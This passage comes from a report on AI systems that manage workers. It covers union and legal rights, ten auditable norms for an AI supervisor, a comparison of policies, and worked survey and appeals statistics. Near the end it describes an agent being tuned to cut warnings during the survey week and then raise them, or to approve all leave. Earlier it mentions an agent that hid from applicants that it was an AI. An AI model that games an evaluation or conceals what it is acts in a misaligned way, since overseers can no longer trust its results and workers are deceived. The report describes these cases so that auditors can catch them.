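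A union can negotiate the rule itself. It can also ask for figures on all 400 pickers, which would show a pattern that no single appeal reveals, and it can object on behalf of people who are afraid to give their names. Many union contracts already contain a grievance procedure with fixed deadlines, a representative for the worker and, as a last step, an outside arbitrator who can order back pay. Few companies offer an outside arbitrator in their own appeals process.

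But most private-sector workers in the United States have no union, and many gig workers there have no legal right to bargain collectively because they count as independent contractors. California gave ride-hailing drivers this right in 2025, but elsewhere a driver may have only an individual appeal. A union can also overlook a minority. Most pickers might accept a target of 100 items an hour in exchange for a bonus. That target would be hard on Karl, who picks 83, so he needs rights that his colleagues can't bargain away.

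European unions report automated dismissals, invasive surveillance and opaque decisions, according to industriAll Europe, a federation of industrial unions. They want binding rules on AI in the Quality Jobs Act as well as negotiation. Legal rights strengthen the unions' bargaining position. The Uber and Ola drivers relied on individual rights to data, but a union and a campaign group brought them together and helped pay for the cases. Wikipedia's editors also got further by arguing in one place than they would have by each restoring their own edits.

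Collective rights can be useless without access to an expert. A representative who receives a list of forty factors and their weights may not know which one keeps sending the same four pickers to the heavy aisle. The Platform Work Directive lets platform workers' representatives call on an expert of their choice, and a platform with more than 250 workers in the country must cover the expert's reasonable costs. Rosa's representatives have no such right under the directive, because she works in a warehouse.

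## Norms for an AI supervisor and how to check them

The law lets Rosa's employer decide most of how its software treats her. General guidelines on AI ethics won't help much either, since fewer than one in five mention international labour standards, according to Human Resources Director's *AI ethics guidelines overlook labour standards, ILO paper finds* (2026). An employer that wants to treat workers decently therefore needs its own list of norms.

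The ten norms below follow from the evidence on assigning work, monitoring workers, explaining decisions and dismissing people. Each comes with a test that an outsider could run, because otherwise a company could claim to follow a norm and no outsider could check.

### What the system should do

1. The system identifies itself as a machine, in its first message and whenever anyone asks. Workers need to know this to judge what a promise from it is worth and whom to see when it can't help. An auditor can put the question to the agent in twenty different wordings, including "Are you in the office today?", and then ask workers who they think wrote last week's messages. Honesty can lower output, as it did in Tong and colleagues' call centre. Recruiters may object most, since disclosure might put off good applicants, which was Luna's reason for keeping quiet.

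2. The reason it gives is the one that decided the case. A worker with a false reason changes the wrong behaviour and appeals on the wrong ground. The auditor takes fifty decisions, deletes the stated reason from each record and runs the decision again. If the result stays the same, the stated reason was either false or incomplete. For this to work, the company has to store the rule and the data behind every decision. Fraud investigators will object that true reasons teach people how to cheat. They have a point while an investigation is open, which justifies a delay but not a made-up reason.

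3. The worker can answer before a penalty takes effect, and the answer can change it. The test has two parts. The auditor counts the penalties that began before the worker had a working day in which to reply, which should be none outside emergencies. Then the auditor gives the agent pairs of replies that differ in one relevant fact, such as whether a colleague had fainted, and compares the results. Penalties will arrive a few days later than they do now. Shift managers will say that people invent excuses, and some people will, but a manager can check an excuse.

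4. It criticizes nobody in front of others. This covers named league tables as well as the screen above Rosa's packing line. An auditor can walk round the building at a shift change, photograph every screen and list who can open each report. The norm costs a company only whatever extra effort public rankings produce. Some of the objections will come from workers at the top of the table, who enjoy being there. Showing only the top ten names doesn't quite solve the problem, because everyone can work out who is missing.

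5. It applies each rule the same way every time, and a change counts only from a date that workers know in advance. Otherwise workers can't know which rules are in force, as happened at Luna's shop. To catch this, an auditor can search the time clock for everyone who has broken the lateness rule and compare the names with the warnings that went out. After a model upgrade, the auditor should also replay a hundred old cases and read each one that now comes out differently. The drawback is that a perfectly steady system has none of the mercy of a team leader who ignores a late start because somebody's mother is ill. A company can write such exceptions down and offer them to everyone, though team leaders will dislike losing their discretion, as will the workers who have benefited from it.

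6. A person takes the grave decisions: dismissal, unpaid suspension, pay cuts and anything that depends on a worker's health. Andon Labs promised that nobody's livelihood would depend on an AI's judgement alone, but Fortune reports that it added "For now." Having a person on the form isn't enough. A recruiting director interviewed for *From Tool to Agent* said that once the AI has made its recommendation, "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending." An auditor can therefore plant ten wrong recommendations among the real ones, stop them before they reach any worker, and count how many the reviewer rejects. Platforms may reply that software is more consistent than a tired reviewer at the end of a shift. That could well be true, but a dismissed worker still needs somebody who can answer for the decision.

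### What the employer should do

7. One named manager answers for the system and can switch it off. Otherwise the employer and the supplier can each blame the other. The auditor asks ten workers for the manager's name, then asks the manager to suspend one rule by the end of the day. *From Tool to Agent* recommends settling this before a system goes in, by asking where the AI sits in the chain of decisions, who will be accountable for its outputs, and what workers will need as a result. The manager may protest that she can't answer for a score whose workings the supplier keeps secret. She is right, so the purchase contract should require the supplier to disclose them.

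8. The employer collects only the data that a decision needs. Intrusive surveillance and excessive data collection both appear among the risks to workers in Human Resources Director's *AI adoption raises psychosocial risks at work, ILO warns*. An auditor can list every field that the system records and ask which decision uses it. If nobody knows, the company should stop recording it. Some people will then abuse a break that nobody times. Security staff and analysts will want to keep everything in case it proves useful, and some workers may agree with them, because a detailed log can clear someone of a false accusation. The company could keep such a log for a few weeks and open it only when the worker asks.

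9. The employer gives reviewers enough time for appeals and also checks a sample of the warnings that nobody appealed. The tests are the minutes spent on each case, the share of decisions that reviewers change, and what happens to people afterwards. If workers who appealed lose more hours over the next three months than similar workers who accepted their warnings, the company has probably been punishing them. The cost is mostly managers' time. The finance department will ask why it should pay to look for mistakes that nobody has complained about.

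10. Workers have a say before the system arrives and again whenever a target changes. The employer should be able to point to something that it altered because they objected. If a year of meetings has altered nothing, the meetings are probably for show. Purchasing managers will complain about the delay, and a worker like Karl may worry that his faster colleagues will outvote him. The employer also has to replace some of the ordinary conversation that the software removes. A crew member at a chain told the *From Tool to Agent* researchers, "I miss the connections I had with managers or even other workers."

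Some of these norms can conflict. For example, steady rules conflict with attention to circumstances whenever a worker has a good excuse that the rule doesn't mention. The best a company can do is record why it made the exception and make the same exception for the next worker with that excuse. A small employer that can't manage all ten norms should probably start with the chance to reply and the check on unappealed warnings, because these are the most likely to expose failures in the rest.

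### How published proposals compare

In *Designing Fair AI for Managing Employees in Organizations*, Robert and colleagues (2020) also start from organizational justice. They propose four features for an AI system that manages people: transparency about how it works, explanations in terms that people understand, visual presentation of the information, and voice, meaning a way for workers to respond. They suggest a measure for each. When the system treats someone unfairly, they want it to make amends, for instance by apologizing or releasing information it had withheld. Of the 25 papers they reviewed, only six covered interactional fairness and none covered redress.

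Rosa could have all four features and still lose her Saturday, because they help her exchange information with the system but don't oblige anyone to change the decision. The ten norms therefore put more weight on penalties, appeals and who has authority. Robert and colleagues also hold that only workers can judge whether they have been treated respectfully. Only workers can judge whether they feel respected, but Rosa can't tell a true reason from a plausible one by reading it, so an audit needs the rerun decisions as well as the questionnaire.

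Later guidance agrees most on human control. Concordia (2026), a Romanian employers' confederation, took part in a European project whose guidelines rest on two principles. The first is that humans stay in control of workplace algorithms, and the second is respect for human dignity and protection against excessive surveillance. Members of the European Parliament want human oversight of every decision that an algorithmic management system makes or supports, according to ITPro's *EU lawmakers want to limit the use of ‘algorithmic management’ systems*.

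Anthropic's *Usage Policy* sets rules for businesses that use its models, including the Claude models behind Luna. Before anyone acts on a high-risk recommendation, a qualified person with the authority to change it must "meaningfully review" it. The business must also tell the person affected that it used AI. According to ConductAtlas, a website that tracks such policies, the high-risk areas include employment, and the current version dates from 12 November 2026. If a first written warning counts as high-risk, a company using Claude could not send Rosa the polite warning that no human had read. The policy also forbids using the models to humiliate people, to convince them that they are dealing with a human, or to infer their emotions except for medical or safety reasons.

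These rules cover much of the list. But the requirements for high-risk uses don't include giving reasons, hearing the worker first or offering an appeal. The ban on tracking people applies only where they haven't consented, and a picker who consents by signing her employment contract hasn't had much choice. Enforcement is also between Anthropic and its customer. Anthropic can warn a business or cut off its access, which might prevent another bad warning to a worker but wouldn't restore a shift someone has already lost. And the business doesn't have to tell workers which model it uses, so a worker may not know which company's policy to invoke.

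The Welsh Government's *Managing technology that manages people* (2025) is probably the closest match to all ten norms. The government, public employers and unions agreed on it, and it applies to bodies such as councils and NHS trusts. It makes a senior manager accountable for each system and for the decisions that rely on it. Managers should be able to ignore the system or turn it off, and the organization must be willing to stop using it altogether. Worker representatives get time, funding for outside advice, and periodic access to the system to examine its decisions.

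However, the right that would help Rosa most, a personal explanation of a significant decision before it takes effect, is optional. Employers and unions "may also agree" to it. The guidance also tells employers to audit the system and lists sensible questions, such as whether the system does what it should and whether bias checks "give good results". But it doesn't define a good result, so two employers could reach opposite conclusions from the same audit figures.

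Unions want more than decent treatment by the software. *Guidance on using AI and algorithmic management in the Welsh public sector*, from Britain's union federation, the TUC, says that employers shouldn't introduce AI to cut staff, and should retrain people whose tasks take less time. Many employers would dispute this more strongly than any of the ten norms, since they often buy the system to lower staff costs. Digital Watch's *UK Trades Union Congress outlines recommendations to ensure AI improves working lives* reports that the TUC had earlier proposed a right not to be dismissed or otherwise harmed because of inaccurate data. That right would cover Rosa's fourteen minutes even if everybody had followed the procedure. At the European level, ETUC's *Negotiating the Algorithm* (2025) is a manual for unions that want to control and limit such systems through bargaining.

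*Regulating AI at Work* (2026), a policy blueprint from Oxford, would ban some practices instead of asking employers to carry them out well. Its options include bans on automated termination and some kinds of monitoring, and annual impact assessments. One reason it gives is that relying on AI distances managers from decisions they are supposed to control and understand. A ban is easier to check than a norm because an inspector only needs to establish that the practice exists. But banning a type of monitoring would stop the uses that protect workers as well as those that demean them.

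Most of these documents bind nobody outside a particular sector or contract. The US Department of Labor's 2024 principles, which according to the law firm Littler asked for "early and regular" input from workers, were also only recommendations. Checking whether employers follow such norms also requires workplace visits, and the global union federation IndustriALL notes that the ILO's 2026 conclusions on AI in manufacturing recognize the need for stronger labour inspection.

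### An audit in numbers: the survey

A hypothetical parcel depot employs 800 sorters, 400 in each of two halls. An AI agent has supervised the north hall for a year, while human team leaders still run the south hall. The company wants to know whether the agent treats people with respect.

It begins with the interpersonal items from Colquitt's scale and has to decide how many people to ask. Too small a survey would probably miss a real gap, and managers would then announce that there wasn't one. The number needed in each hall is

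$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{d^2} = \frac{2 \times 7.84}{0.3^2} \approx 175$$

Here *d* is the smallest difference worth detecting, in standard deviations. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the survey an 80% chance (its power) of detecting a difference of that size if it exists. A *d* of 0.3 is a reasonable choice because it is slightly below the smallest gap in respect that Chun and colleagues found.

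The depot therefore needs answers from 44% of each hall. To detect a difference half as large, it would need four times as many people, or about 700 in each hall, which is more than work there. In a smaller workplace with 20 people in each group, the survey could reliably detect only a *d* of about 0.9 or more. At a shop with three employees, somebody should talk to them instead of running a survey.

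Even 175 is optimistic, because the formula treats every answer as independent. Sorters on the same team share a team leader and the same broken conveyor, so their answers tend to resemble one another. With teams of 20 and a fairly small correlation of 0.05 between teammates, the requirement nearly doubles:

$$175 \times (1 + 19 \times 0.05) \approx 341$$

The company would then need 85% of each hall to respond. It could instead survey the same people before and after the agent arrives, which requires far fewer people. Ignoring team effects, about 90 people are enough if each person's two answers correlate at 0.5. But if the second survey falls in the December rush, the company might blame the agent for problems caused by the extra parcels.

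Comparing the halls has a similar weakness. The north hall may be colder or always have had worse managers. A survey from before the agent arrived would show whether the gap is new.

### An audit in numbers: the appeals

The agent issued 1,000 warnings in the north hall during the year. Sorters appealed 60 of them and won 24. The manager reports that only 6% of warnings led to an appeal and that reviewers overturned only 2.4%, and concludes that the system is accurate.

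The auditor draws 100 of the other 940 warnings at random and investigates each one properly, by looking at the conveyor logs, asking the team leader and talking to the sorter. Twelve turn out to be wrong. If the sample is typical, about 12% of all the unappealed warnings are wrong:

$$0.12 \times 940 \approx 113$$

| | Warnings | Wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appealed | 60 | 24 | 40% |
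| Not appealed | 940 | about 113 | 12% |
| All | 1,000 | about 137 | 14% |

So the true error rate is nearly six times the manager's figure, and appeals caught only about 18% of the errors:

$$\frac{24}{24 + 113} \approx 0.18$$

The manager wrongly treated silence as agreement. Some sorters will have missed the deadline, expected to lose or feared the team leader. Of the appeals that were made, 40% succeeded, which suggests that people mostly appealed when they had a strong case. But many others with a strong case stayed silent.

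A sample of 100 gives only a rough estimate. The 95% interval for the error rate runs from about 7% to 20%, or roughly 65 to 190 wrong warnings among the 940. Appeals could therefore have caught between 11% and 27% of the errors. The company shouldn't present 113 as an exact count in its annual report. But the uncertainty hardly affects the decision, because even at the most favourable figure, nearly three-quarters of the wrong warnings still stood.

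The depot could narrow the range by at least half by checking 400 warnings instead of 100. At 25 minutes each and €30 an hour, the cost would rise from €1,250 to €5,000. The money might be better spent investigating the twelve errors already found. Suppose seven of them happened because the log recorded a stopped conveyor as idle time. The company could then search the records for every warning issued during a stoppage and cancel those too, including the ones outside the sample.

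Some errors will be impossible to confirm. Months later, nobody may remember whether a sorter was helping a colleague. If the auditor counts such cases as correct, the audit may understate the system's error rate. Suppose 15 of the 88 warnings that passed were undecidable. The share of errors in the sample could then be from 12% to 27%, which adds more uncertainty than the sampling did. The auditor should report these cases separately, and the company should ask why it is punishing people on evidence that nobody can check.

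The calculation also assumes that the 36 rejected appeals deserved to fail. Twelve errors are too few to show whether the agent treats some workers more harshly than others. If the auditor suspects that agency workers receive more wrong warnings and appeal less, a separate sample of their warnings would be worth the extra expense.

### How the audit can mislead

Fear can distort the survey as much as it distorts appeals. *Perceived algorithmic evaluation and job satisfaction among older employees* surveyed workers at 12 Chinese financial firms. Human resources departments helped invite 400 employees, and all 400 completed the first questionnaire, which suggests that some may not have felt free to decline. The researchers promised anonymity, but that only helps if workers believe the promise. At the depot, a form that asks for team, age and length of service could immediately identify a 61-year-old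 sorter.

The depot could measure this fear by having its HR department invite a random half of the sorters and an outside organization invite the rest. If those invited by HR answer more favourably, the difference is a rough estimate of how much they are holding back. It is probably an underestimate, since some sorters will suspect that the outsiders report to HR.

People who have left can't answer at all. Suppose the north hall's average rating for respect was 3.4 out of 5 before the agent arrived. During the year 100 of the 400 sorters quit, and they would have rated it 2.0. The 300 who stayed rate it 3.6. The company sees an improvement from 3.4 to 3.6, but the average for everyone the agent supervised has fallen:

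$$\frac{300 \times 3.6 + 100 \times 2.0}{400} = 3.2$$

Some people drop out even when there is only a short gap between questionnaires. In the Chinese study, 256 of the 400 employees answered the third questionnaire, about two months after the first, and the researchers used 223 after removing careless and unmatched responses. The depot should keep leavers' contact details, with their permission, send them the survey a few months after they leave, when they no longer need a reference, and pay them for half an hour of their time.

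Low expectations are harder to correct for. A sorter who has only worked under shouting managers may give 4 out of 5 to an agent that merely ignores him. The Andon Market employee who enjoyed his easy job might have given Luna a good score for the same reason. To adjust for this, survey researchers sometimes ask everyone to rate a supervisor in the same short story, such as one who reads out a worker's mistakes to the whole team, as well as their own workplace. If the north hall rates that supervisor 3.2 for respect and the south hall rates him 2.1, the two halls are using different standards, and the auditor shouldn't compare their other ratings directly. This method works only if people apply the same standard to the story as to their own boss, which they may not.

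The last problem arises when the company adjusts the agent to raise its survey score. Suppose the agent normally issues about 20 warnings a week, but after the adjustment it issues five in the week of the survey and 35 the week after. The score rises even though the sorters get as many warnings as before. A developer who keeps whichever version scores best can produce this result without planning or noticing it. A subtler version of the agent might approve every request for leave, as Luna and Mona did.

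An auditor can guard against this by choosing the survey dates without telling the company and by plotting warnings week by week. The auditor can also withhold some measures, such as the error rate among unappealed warnings, from anyone who adjusts the system. If a manager's bonus depends on having few overturned warnings, the easiest way to earn it is to reject more appeals, so the auditor should also reopen a random selection of rejected appeals.
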